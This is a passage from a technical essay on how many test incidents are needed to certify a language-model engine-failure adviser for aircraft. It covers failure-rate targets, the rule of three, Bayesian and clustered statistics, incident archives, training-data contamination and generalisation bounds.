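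There is still a good case for giving software a failure probability. Daniels and Tudor wrote partly in answer to Ladkin and Littlewood, who accept that a program always fails in the same circumstances but point out that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. On this view, the randomness is in the circumstances the program encounters. The argument fits the engine adviser well because the warnings it receives arrive unpredictably, and the adviser adds some randomness if it draws its words at random. The resulting failure probability describes the adviser together with the warnings it receives, so the same adviser would have a different probability on a fleet with different engine faults.

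*On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) also took this approach, with an older kind of AI. It defined reliability as the probability that a planning system successfully plans and carries out its response to each request before a deadline. The paper noted that such a system can fail even after its developers have removed every bug. A language model can likewise run exactly as programmed and still recommend shutting down the wrong engine.

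### From flight hours to recommendations

A test of the engine adviser counts recommendations, whereas the targets count flight hours. To convert one into the other, suppose that crews need the adviser's help once per 10,000 flight hours. Suppose also that they fail to notice one wrong recommendation in ten, and that every one they miss leads to the failure condition in question. If the adviser is wrong with probability *p*, then

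failure conditions per hour = 1/10,000 × *p* × 1/10 = *p*/100,000.

To meet the target for hazardous failures of one in 10 million hours, *p* can then be at most 1 in 100, or at most 1 in 10,000 to meet the target for catastrophic failures of one in a billion hours.

These results depend heavily on the two assumptions. If crews needed advice every 100 hours, the permitted rates would be 100 times lower. If they caught none of the errors, the rates would be ten times lower. The major target of one in 100,000 hours is too lenient on its own. It allows *p* to be 1, so an adviser that was wrong every time would just meet it, because so few flights would need its help. No sensible regulator would accept such an adviser, so the hourly target needs to be paired with a minimum standard for the advice itself.

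FAA guidance supports part of this calculation. For a system that protects against an event such as a cargo fire, it relates the required reliability to the probability of the event. But it does not let an applicant make a risk specific to certain operations or phases of flight look smaller by averaging it over a whole flight. The FAA also usually assigns a probability of 1 to conditions that the aircraft is designed to meet, so the calculation for advice on where to land in low cloud would have to treat the cloud as certain, unlike a rare engine fault.

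The one-in-ten figure for crews has no such support. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to quantify the probability of crew errors. If an applicant shows that the crew will recognise a problem and can deal with it without excessive workload, the analysis treats the crew's action as successful. Otherwise, the applicant changes the design. Crews may not easily recognise a wrong recommendation written in fluent, confident prose. Until someone has measured how often they catch bad advice, the cautious assumption is that they never do. Under that assumption, the permitted rates are 1 in 1,000 for a hazardous failure condition and 1 in 100,000 for a catastrophic one.

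Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the crew's mistakes are independent of the adviser's. If one faulty sensor feeds both the oil-pressure gauge and the adviser, both will be wrong at once, and the crew will catch far fewer than nine in ten of the adviser's errors. The target for a hazardous failure condition also has to cover every other cause of that condition. If engineers allotted the adviser a tenth of the target, its permitted error rate in the original example would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

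### How many clean cases

The number of test cases follows from the same reasoning as the 26% bound for ten engine warnings. An adviser that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out *p* at 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

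For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3.00, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 cases without a failure, and each tenfold reduction in the target rate requires ten times as many cases.

| Rate to rule out | Clean cases needed (95%) | Cases needed if one fails (95%) | Clean cases needed (99%) |
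|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, for judging existing software by its history. For systems that act only on demand, the table requires 300 failure-free demands at the lowest safety level and 300,000 at the highest, at 95% confidence. Both figures follow from the rule of three.

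In the original example, the hazardous target would require 299 clean cases and the catastrophic target 29,956. A team could plausibly write and review 299 different engine incidents, or collect them in service. At one warning per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would produce about 300 warnings a year. The same fleet would have to fly for about a century to produce 29,956.

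A test this short would also fail many advisers that meet the target. An adviser with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail the test about one time in four. A developer who expects to pass needs either an adviser far better than the target or a longer test that allows some failures.

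### What one failure does to the count

If the plan allows for one failure, the chance that an adviser with failure rate *p* passes is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

Setting this to 0.05 gives the third column of the table. One failure raises the number of cases required by 58%, from roughly 3/*p* (the rule of three) to roughly 4.74/*p*.

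The developer has to choose the rule before the test begins. Suppose the plan is for 299 cases without a failure, but one case fails and the developer extends the test to 473. An adviser with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing all of the first 299 cases, and a 2.6% chance of failing one of them and then passing the 174 added cases. The total chance of approving it is therefore 7.6%, so the developer can no longer claim 95% confidence.

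A developer who finds a fault will usually want to fix it, but all the earlier results, successes as well as failures, then come from a version of the adviser that no longer exists. Daniels and Tudor therefore argue that testing must restart after a failure or any other change to the software, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. They compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times while its developers fix each fault. Neither has a known defect at the end, but only the first program's record gives any reason to expect another 10,000 hours without failure. With a language model, the fix might be a new instruction in the prompt or further training, and either could change its answers to warnings unrelated to the fault.

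### When past successes mislead

Daniels and Tudor's more basic objection is that these formulas assume the same probability of failure on every run. They imagine a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. By the rule of three, 65,535 clean runs would put the failure rate below about 1 in 22,000. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

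Language models have this kind of weakness. In the air traffic control test, each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely, so a model's chance of failing depended on what it had already said. An adviser that starts a new conversation for each engine warning avoids this problem, so the formula fits it better. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs. The adviser's test cases would also need the same mix of faults, dates, weather and aircraft configurations as real service.

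Even then, an average failure rate does not show where the failures are. Daniels and Tudor cite evidence that software defects cluster, with about 80% of the components in one numerical library showing none. Nine of the twelve models in the emergency-procedures test failed every time they were tested on electrical fires. An adviser could likewise average a 1% failure rate because it is always wrong about one particular warning out of a hundred. If the 299 test cases did not include that warning, the adviser would pass, and every crew that saw the warning would get bad advice.

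These objections limit what clean cases can establish, but I would not go as far as Daniels and Tudor, who call the approach "fundamentally flawed".

 Where their objections apply, the true number of cases is higher, so the formula still gives a minimum that a test must reach.

### Where testing runs out

Without converting the catastrophic target to recommendations, the rule of three requires 3 billion flight hours without a failure. One copy of the software would have to run continuously for about 340,000 years. Daniels and Tudor report 27,012 commercial jets in service. If all of them carried the same software and flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need about 37 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

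In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the standard statistical methods require excessive testing. They found the same problem with reliability growth models, which track how failures become rarer as developers fix faults and then extrapolate the trend.

According to Daniels and Tudor, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They accepted that good design might achieve such extreme reliability, but argued that nobody would know it had done so until the product had been in use for a very long time. They did not expect better mathematics to change this. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

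Self-driving cars face the same difficulty, although their target is much less demanding. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars do no worse than the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At that speed, the rate for human drivers is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

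The argument applies fully when everything depends on the software, as in a flight control system that works continuously. It does not rule out testing the engine adviser, which has a much easier target because crews rarely need it and often catch its mistakes. But if the assessment gives no credit for the crew's checks, the catastrophic target rises from 29,956 clean cases to 299,572, which is again too many for testing alone.

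### Adding evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. Assessors start with a prior, which describes how plausible they find each possible failure rate. They then multiply the plausibility of each rate by the probability of getting the test results if that rate were true, and rescale the products so that they total 1.

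If the assessors start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, they need 298 cases without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. This is almost the same as the classical answer. If an earlier version of the adviser has already handled 200 independent cases without a failure, and those cases count in full, the new version needs only 98 more. If the assessors give the earlier cases half weight because the model has changed, it needs 198. The choice of weight can change the number of cases needed by 100 or more, and this calculation can't show which weight is right.

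A full prior also requires assessors to have an opinion about every possible failure rate, and few people could defend all those opinions. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Assessors might state only that, given how the team built and checked the adviser, they are 80% sure its failure rate is no more than 0.1%. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the adviser among all those that fit this statement.

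In this example, the target is a failure rate of no more than 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.1%, the worst rate that the statement allows for a good adviser. It puts the other 20% just above 1%, where a bad adviser is hardest to expose. The odds that the adviser is good therefore start at 4 to 1. Each clean case multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because a good adviser is slightly more likely to get it right. To reach 95% confidence, the odds must rise to 19 to 1:

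4 × (0.999/0.99)^*n* ≥ 19, which gives *n* = 173.

The prior evidence reduces the number of clean cases needed from the classical test's 299 to 173. If the assessors were 90% sure at the start, they would need only 83. If they were 50% sure, they would need 326, more than the classical test requires, so weak prior evidence doesn't help under this method.

With this method, failure-free testing may also add no confidence. Suppose the assessors are 80% sure only that the failure rate is below the 1% target. The least favourable prior then puts good advisers at 1% and bad ones barely above it, so no number of failure-free cases can separate the two, and the confidence stays at 80%. A single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero unless the assessors can defend a more detailed prior, because in the worst case all the good advisers were perfect, and the failure rules out a perfect adviser.

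For the catastrophic target in the original example, accepting 80% confidence that the rate is no more than 1 in 100,000 would reduce the number of cases required from 29,956 to 17,312. The test would still be very large, and somebody would have to justify the 80%.

### Does aviation's usual answer cover learned models?

Aviation has approved software for critical functions for decades without tests showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The field answers Butler and Finelli by arguing that careful development, redundancy and a long service record together give enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor reply that in the almost 30 years since then, no hull loss in passenger service has been attributed to DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements correctly.

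The DO-178B record is impressive, but it leaves out errors in the requirements. Daniels and Tudor point to accidents in which the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway after its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late, partly because the software waited for weight on both main wheels. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software applied nose-down trim as specified after a sensor failed. Investigators can separate these errors from coding mistakes in conventional software, but often can't in a language model, because no detailed requirement states what it should recommend for each combination of readings. The errors left out of the record would be among the adviser's main risks.

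The record also comes from a particular way of developing software. It would be reasonable prior evidence for the next program that a team writes to DO-178C, but a language model has not been through that process, and learning assurance, EASA's replacement for it, has no comparable history. The FAA accepts service experience from similar systems, but for complex systems with hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions it expects close similarity in both design and use. The applicant also typically needs all the design data for the earlier system. A company that builds an adviser on another firm's general-purpose model is unlikely to have that data.

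Redundancy could reduce the testing needed, but only with evidence that two advisers' errors are independent. If they were, and each adviser was wrong 1% of the time, both would be wrong together in only 1 case in 10,000. Testing each adviser on 299 cases would then seem to be enough to meet the catastrophic rate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish independence at extreme levels of reliability. To show directly that the advisers fail together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a team would need 29,956 cases without a joint failure, the same number as for a single adviser.

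Experience suggests the errors would not be independent. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which participants independently wrote programs to the same requirements. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Hatton later used the same data to estimate that a majority vote among three versions would still be five to nine times more reliable than a single version, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than independent errors would have given. Language models may do worse, since they learn from much of the same text. Three of the four models whose reasoning Yuan and colleagues examined closed the Piper's cowl flap during an engine fire, so a majority vote among the four would have made the same mistake.

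Certification flights are too small a sample to establish failure probabilities, according to the FAA's guidance for small aircraft. The guidance requires a root-cause analysis and a correction for every failure during these flights that affects safety. A neural network has no faulty line of code to find, so an engineer may be able to show which inputs lead to bad advice but not whether a correction has removed the cause.

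Designing the aircraft so that less depends on any one component is the part of aviation's approach that carries over best. For example, the adviser could be allowed to list airports and display the shutdown procedure but not to recommend a shutdown. If the developer could show that the adviser's worst errors would then be hazardous instead of catastrophic, the test would shrink from 29,956 clean cases to 299 under the original assumptions.

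## How many incidents does a test need, and which kinds?

Even a test of 299 clean cases is several times larger than the next study De Morais and colleagues propose. They have tried their method on one engine anomaly and propose testing it on 10 to 50 incidents or more, from different aircraft types, flight phases, severities, regions and periods.

If a model handled 50 incidents without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.8%, compared with 26% after ten. A model that fails on one incident in 20 would have a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50. But a model that fails on one in 100 would have only a 39% chance, so a test of this size would usually miss its failures.

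A test that covers many kinds of incident needs a large number of incidents. Five classes of aircraft, six flight phases and three grades of severity make 90 combinations, and adding four regions and three periods makes 1,080. If 50 incidents fell at random into the 90 combinations, about 51 combinations would have none. Most of the others would have only one, and a tester can learn very little about a combination from a single clean incident. Ten incidents in each of the 90 combinations would require 900 incidents, and the upper bound for each combination would still be 26%.

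Fifty incidents are more useful for studying one factor at a time, because each incident counts towards an aircraft class, a phase and a severity. An even spread gives ten incidents per aircraft class, about eight per phase and about 17 per severity grade. If the system handled them all without error, the upper bounds on its error rate would be 26%, 31% and 16% respectively. De Morais and colleagues plan to compare categories by analysis of variance, which checks whether group averages differ by more than the scatter within groups would explain. Ten incidents spread across five aircraft classes would provide only two per class for estimating that scatter.

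### Why more questions add so little

The 53-item questionnaire makes such a study look much larger than it is. Fifty incidents would produce 2,650 answers, but answers on the same incident are not independent. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 if they are no more alike than answers on different incidents, and 1 if the model always gets an incident's questions all right or all wrong.

A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also quotes, converts this correlation into a design effect:

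design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of questions per incident. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 52 = 16.6, so the 2,650 answers carry the information of about 160.

| Incidents | Questions on each | Answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
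|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 530 | 16.6 | 32 |
| 50 | 53 | 2,650 | 16.6 | 160 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 265 | 10 | 2,650 | 3.7 | 716 |

With 50 incidents and this correlation, the last column cannot exceed 167 (50 divided by 0.3), however many questions are asked. Cutting the questionnaire from 53 questions to ten would lose only about 15% of the information, and the researchers could use the time saved to add more incidents.

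The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a study of one incident can't estimate it. Results from other language model tests suggest that it is reasonable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors with and without an allowance for grouping. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the allowance made the standard error 3.05 times larger. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, and Kish's formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.54. The same calculation gives about 0.28 for a set of maths problems that each appear in ten languages, and 0.09 for another reading test. The 2,650 answers would be equivalent to about 430 independent ones if the correlation were 0.1, and about 98 if it were 0.5.

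Suppose a model answers 78% of the 2,650 questions correctly. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from 76% to 80%. With a design effect of 16.6, it runs from 72% to 84%.

The design effect applies to average scores like this one. For the rate of incidents on which the model gives unsafe advice, the sample size is 50, however many questions each incident has. If the model gives no unsafe advice on any of the 50 incidents, the upper bound on that rate is 5.8%. Applying the rule of three to the 160 equivalent answers would wrongly give 1.9%.

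### Intervals for a small, grouped test

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of grouping from the results themselves. For each incident, the tester counts the correct answers and subtracts the number expected at the model's average score. If *D* is that difference and *n* is the total number of answers, then

standard error = √(sum of *D*² over all incidents) / *n*.

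Suppose a model is tested on ten incidents with ten questions each, and it answers every question correctly for eight incidents and incorrectly for the other two, for an average of 80%. If the 100 answers were independent, the standard error would be 4 percentage points. But *D* is 2 for each of the eight good incidents and −8 for each of the two bad ones, so the squares add up to 160 and the standard error is about 12.6 points. Ten incidents with one question each, with eight answered correctly, would give the same standard error.

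Clustered standard errors require a fairly large number of incidents, because they tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Most of the range that De Morais and colleagues propose is therefore too low to rely on clustered standard errors alone.

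*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the common methods on simulated tests with known true scores. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus about two standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Even with 100 independent questions, these intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. In small tests with grouped questions, intervals from clustered standard errors also missed the true score too often. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups reached the intended rate at every sample size. The comparison favoured that model because the simulated data followed the model's assumptions. When the data were changed to break those assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

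If each incident counts as a pass or a fail, the Wilson interval is an easier remedy, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend it. Suppose an adviser fails on two incidents out of 50. The usual interval for its failure rate runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. If the adviser passes all 50, the usual interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that the adviser never fails. An interval based on a clustered standard error also shrinks to zero in this case.

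In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using another popular method, the bootstrap, for small tests. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test's own results. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for a study of ten incidents.

Multilevel models also estimate how much the adviser's reliability varies between incidents. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a version in which each test item has its own probability of a correct answer, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Such a model can show whether an adviser is slightly unreliable everywhere or very unreliable on a few incidents. For example, under one beta distribution, the adviser averages 80% correct but is more likely to be wrong than right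 on about 6% of incidents.

A related technique, smoothing, helps with combinations that contain only a few incidents. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) adjusts the estimate for each small group using information from the other groups. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can hide a local fault. Suppose the adviser fails on 4% of all incidents, and the smoothing gives that average the weight of 20 incidents. If the adviser fails on all three helicopter incidents during approach, the smoothed failure rate for that combination is only about 17%. An engineer should still find out what those three incidents have in common.

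Repeated runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from the model's random choice of words. In one of Miller's examples, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one run, and four reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test.

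Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to get steadier scores. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from one in three to certainty across the questions. It will average 67%, but with the randomness switched off it will always give its more likely answer and score 75%. Testers should therefore run the engine adviser at the temperature it will use in service.

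When another language model judges the answers, its errors also affect the result. Arawjo finds that significance tests on a judge's raw scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. Prediction-powered inference corrects for this by having experts grade a sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of all the answers and 88% of those in the sample, but the experts accept only 80% of the sample. The basic correction subtracts the eight-point difference to give 82%, and the interval becomes wider because the sample is small. The sample should include answers from many incidents, because the judge's errors may also be grouped by incident.

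### Choosing the incidents

To estimate the adviser's failure rate in service, the simplest approach is to draw incidents in the proportions in which crews meet them. But if only 1% of engine warnings are severe, a test of 300 would contain about three severe ones. The tester can include more of them and correct for it afterwards, as in this invented example:

| Severity | Share of warnings in service | Test incidents | Failures | Failure rate | Share × failure rate |
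|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 100 | 2 | 2% | 1.80% |
| Serious | 9% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.45% |
| Severe | 1% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 0.12% |
| All | 100% | 300 | 19 | 6.3% | 2.37% |

The raw failure rate of 6.3% overestimates the rate in service because a third of the test incidents are severe, more than in service. Weighting the failure rate at each severity level by that level's share of real warnings gives 2.4%. This estimate is only about as precise as one from 142 incidents drawn in service proportions, because mild incidents dominate the weighted average and the test has relatively few of them. In return, the tester learns that the adviser fails on about 12% of severe warnings (95% interval 7% to 20%), which a test with only three severe incidents could not have shown.

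The 12% matters more than the average if bad advice on a severe warning can cause a hazardous failure condition, because the safety limit applies to that condition. The tester also has to grade each incident's severity by the situation the crew faced when they had to decide. A flight with a serious oil leak may have ended without damage because the crew handled it well, and grading that incident as mild would put a difficult decision among the easy ones.

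Some faults appear only when particular conditions coincide, such as one aircraft type in one phase of flight. Covering all 90 combinations of aircraft class, flight phase and severity takes at least 90 incidents, but 30 are enough to cover every pair of conditions. The tester chooses one incident for each aircraft class in each phase, and rotates the severities so that every class and every phase occurs with all three. These 30 incidents would include any pair of conditions that causes a fault, but they could miss a fault that needs a specific combination of three. A single incident may also fail to reveal a fault that occurs only some of the time.

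A two-year EASA research project, MLEAP, looked for ways to check whether data are complete and representative. Broadly, a data set is complete if it covers the whole operating domain, and representative if conditions occur in it about as often as in service. In *MLEAP Final report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) describe work on three applications: transcribing controllers' speech, finding damage in images of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. They identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. No method they tried could isolate even some of these factors, and all the methods needed careful expert interpretation. Their experiments with numerical representations of speech gave no useful results.

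Nobody can measure how complete a data set is without already knowing the full range and distribution of what it should contain. Galibert and colleagues also describe how adding enough rare cases for a model to learn them makes the data less representative. In a test set, weights can correct for the extra cases, but only if someone knows how often each kind of case occurs in service. The project leaves these judgments to the developer, who should justify them using the definition of the operating domain. That is sensible advice, but for the engine adviser, experts would have to defend the choice of aircraft classes, phases and severities before any calculation could begin.

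### What incident archives leave out

Two large American archives are obvious sources of test incidents. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and serious incidents.

Voluntary reports are a selected sample. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, note that ASRS over-represents hazards that people noticed and survived, so it has too few catastrophic ones. It also misses many events that crews handled so easily that nobody thought to report them.

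Uneven reporting can greatly distort a test. Suppose crews receive 1,000 low-oil-pressure warnings, of which 900 come from faulty sensors and 100 from real leaks. They report 5% of the false warnings and 60% of the leaks, so the archive holds 45 false warnings and 60 leaks. An adviser that always recommends a shutdown would be right in 57% of the archived cases but only 10% of the cases in service.

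A tester who knows how often crews report each kind of event can correct this too, by weighting the events. Each false warning in the archive would count 20 times and each leak about 1.7 times, which restores the original 900 false warnings and 100 leaks. The archive doesn't contain the reporting rates, but an airline that records every warning automatically could supply them. Weighting can't correct for a kind of event that never reaches the archive.

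Accident reports have a different bias. Investigators often study flights on which the crew's response failed to prevent the accident, but seldom those on which a similar response worked. A model could score well on such cases by recommending anything the crew didn't do. A test therefore also needs incidents that ended safely, including cases where the crew were right to continue.

*Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (Tikayat Ray, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) explains that two ASRS analysts screen each report and that several reports on one event become a single record, which prevents the same incident from counting twice in a test. The analysts sometimes call the reporter for more detail, but they then remove identifying information and destroy the original report, so a tester may have no way to recover a detail missing from the record, such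 as an oil gauge reading.

Testers also need to check the coded categories before using them to fill the 90 combinations. Tikayat Ray and colleagues cite an exercise in which six trained annotators produced 2,400 sets of labels for incident reports and disagreed widely. In an ASRS example that Mascia and colleagues print, the coded fields list a failed flight control computer during climb, but the narrative describes a warning about the wing's slats before landing. The failure and the warning may belong to one event, but a tester who relied only on the codes would file it under "climb".

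The same narrative mentions two earlier maintenance log entries about the fault, but it is unclear when the crew learned of them. If they found out only after landing, a fair test has to leave that sentence out. Reporters already know how the flight ended when they write, so a narrative can easily give the model information the crew did not have.

### Incidents the model may have read

Both archives are public, and developers train models on them. Tikayat Ray and colleagues describe SafeAeroBERT, an earlier language model trained on ASRS and NTSB reports. De Morais and colleagues tuned Phi-3 on public NTSB reports but excluded the incident they used for testing. That precaution can't rule out that a model's original developer trained it on the same report. This is a particular problem with large general-purpose models, because outsiders seldom know everything in their training data.

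A model that has memorized the outcome of an incident may give good advice on it without being able to handle a new one. Suppose a model passes 50 incidents, but reports on 20 of them were in its training data. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it handles new incidents, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 5.8% to 9.5%. The tester often won't know which incidents to exclude.

Unpublished incidents from an airline's own records avoid most of this problem, and maintenance records may also show what was wrong with the engine. The airline would have to keep the reports out of any system whose operator might use them for later training. De Morais and colleagues ran both of their models on local machines to protect confidential data, and doing the same would keep test incidents secret. But one airline's records cover only its own fleet and routes, so relying on them makes it harder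 to cover a range of aircraft types and regions.

A test can also use incidents that happened after the model's training cut-off. The tester must go by the date of the event rather than the report, because a new report may describe an old and well-known accident. The tester must also block web searches, which could find the report. These incidents accumulate slowly, and the fleet in the earlier example would need about a year to produce 299. By then the developer might have a new model with a later cut-off, and its training data could include some of the incidents.

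Testers can also write new scenarios, or have a language model write them. Mascia and colleagues had models generate hazard scenarios in the style of ASRS reports, and linked each one to the most similar real reports in a held-out set. In the configuration they chose as best, 13% of the outputs were invalid, for example because they described a different outcome from the one requested. Giving the model a combination of causes from another algorithm removed these errors.

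Such scenarios could fill empty combinations, but they have the same gaps as the archive they are based on. Mascia and colleagues measured realism by similarity to past reports and did not have experts rate the scenarios. They also distinguish plausibility, which requires only a precedent, from probability, so a plausibility score can't be used as a weight when estimating risk in service. Testing the adviser would still require experts to decide which advice was acceptable in each scenario.

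Altering real incidents can reveal whether a model is relying on memory. It is better to change a fact that affects the decision, for example by making the oil gauge read normal so that it contradicts the warning. A model that remembers the report may then repeat advice that is no longer right. Changing only the airport and the date is a weak test, because the model may still recognise the sequence of events.

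Each altered incident is closely related to its original, so 50 pairs count as 50 independent cases, not 100. Suppose the adviser passes 45 of the originals and 38 of the altered versions. It passes only the original in eight pairs and only the altered version in one. If the alterations made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The drop could mean that the adviser had memorized some of the originals, or that the altered versions are harder. To separate these explanations, the tester can make similar changes to unpublished incidents, which can't have been in the adviser's training data, and check whether its score drops there too.

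## Does a result hold for another aircraft type, another model or a new version?

Suppose the engine adviser passes tests on 299 unpublished incidents, so it can't have passed by remembering them. All the incidents came from one airline's fleet of a single aircraft type, and the tester used one model with one prompt. Then the airline buys a second aircraft type, and the supplier replaces the model.

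The 299 cases without a failure are evidence about new incidents from the same operating domain. They put no limit on the failure rate outside that domain, which includes any second aircraft type. Only evidence about the second type can show that the good results transfer to it.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that EASA draws this boundary at two levels. The operating domain covers the whole system, and a more detailed design domain gives the ranges and distributions of the machine-learned component's inputs. The adviser's operating domain might be one twin-engine jet in cruise, while its design domain would also state how often the oil gauge contradicts the warning. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the system should monitor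 both range and distribution in service. Monitoring range alone could miss a batch of faulty sensors that tripled the share of false warnings while every reading stayed within range.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the examples used to train it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, give a classical example, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound:

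gap ≤ √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*].

Here *n* is the number of independent examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. The dimension *d* measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of examples for which the weights could be set to reproduce any labels, even random ones.

With a dimension of 1,000, a million examples and δ at 5%, the gap is at most 8.7 percentage points. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training examples would therefore be wrong on no more than 9.7% of new cases. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 million examples.

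The bound depends on the family of models and the amount of data, but not on how training went. It is very conservative because it has to hold for every network in the family, including any that merely memorised the examples. For common types of network, the known limit on the dimension grows with the number of weights, the logarithm of that number and the number of layers. Even if the dimension for Phi-3-Mini were no larger than its three billion weights, a one-point gap would require about 370 trillion independent examples.

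Researchers have derived tighter bounds, some of which require compressing the network first. The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes trials of several bounds on aviation networks. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. According to the report, some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them would tend to choose the worse model.

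None of this work concerned an adviser like the one in the example. EASA says its first project with Daedalean rested on certain assumptions and one use case, landing guidance from camera images. The second project used a camera system that spots other aircraft as its example.

Testing also provides a bound on the failure rate that doesn't depend on the size of the network. A set of 299 test cases without a failure rules out a 1% failure rate whether the model has three thousand weights or three billion. For a language model, this is the bound developers can use in practice. Like the classical bound, it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, so neither bound helps with a new aircraft type.

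### The same warning on another aircraft

The right response to low oil pressure depends on the aircraft. On a twin-engine jet, the crew can shut the engine down and land using the other one. On a single-engine Cessna, a shutdown leaves the aircraft gliding, so the pilot may do better to keep the engine running while looking for somewhere to land. On a twin turboprop, the crew must also make sure that the dead engine's propeller has feathered, because otherwise it causes heavy drag. A light piston twin may be unable to stay above high ground on one engine, which can rule out an airport that a jet could reach. One aircraft's checklist may require a shutdown where another's requires reduced power.

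A model's answers can also include equipment from another aircraft type. After Phi-3 mentioned systems that the aircraft in the incident did not have, De Morais and colleagues suggested checking its answers against the aircraft's specifications. That check would catch advice to use a missing system, but not advice that the crew could follow even though it is wrong for their aircraft.

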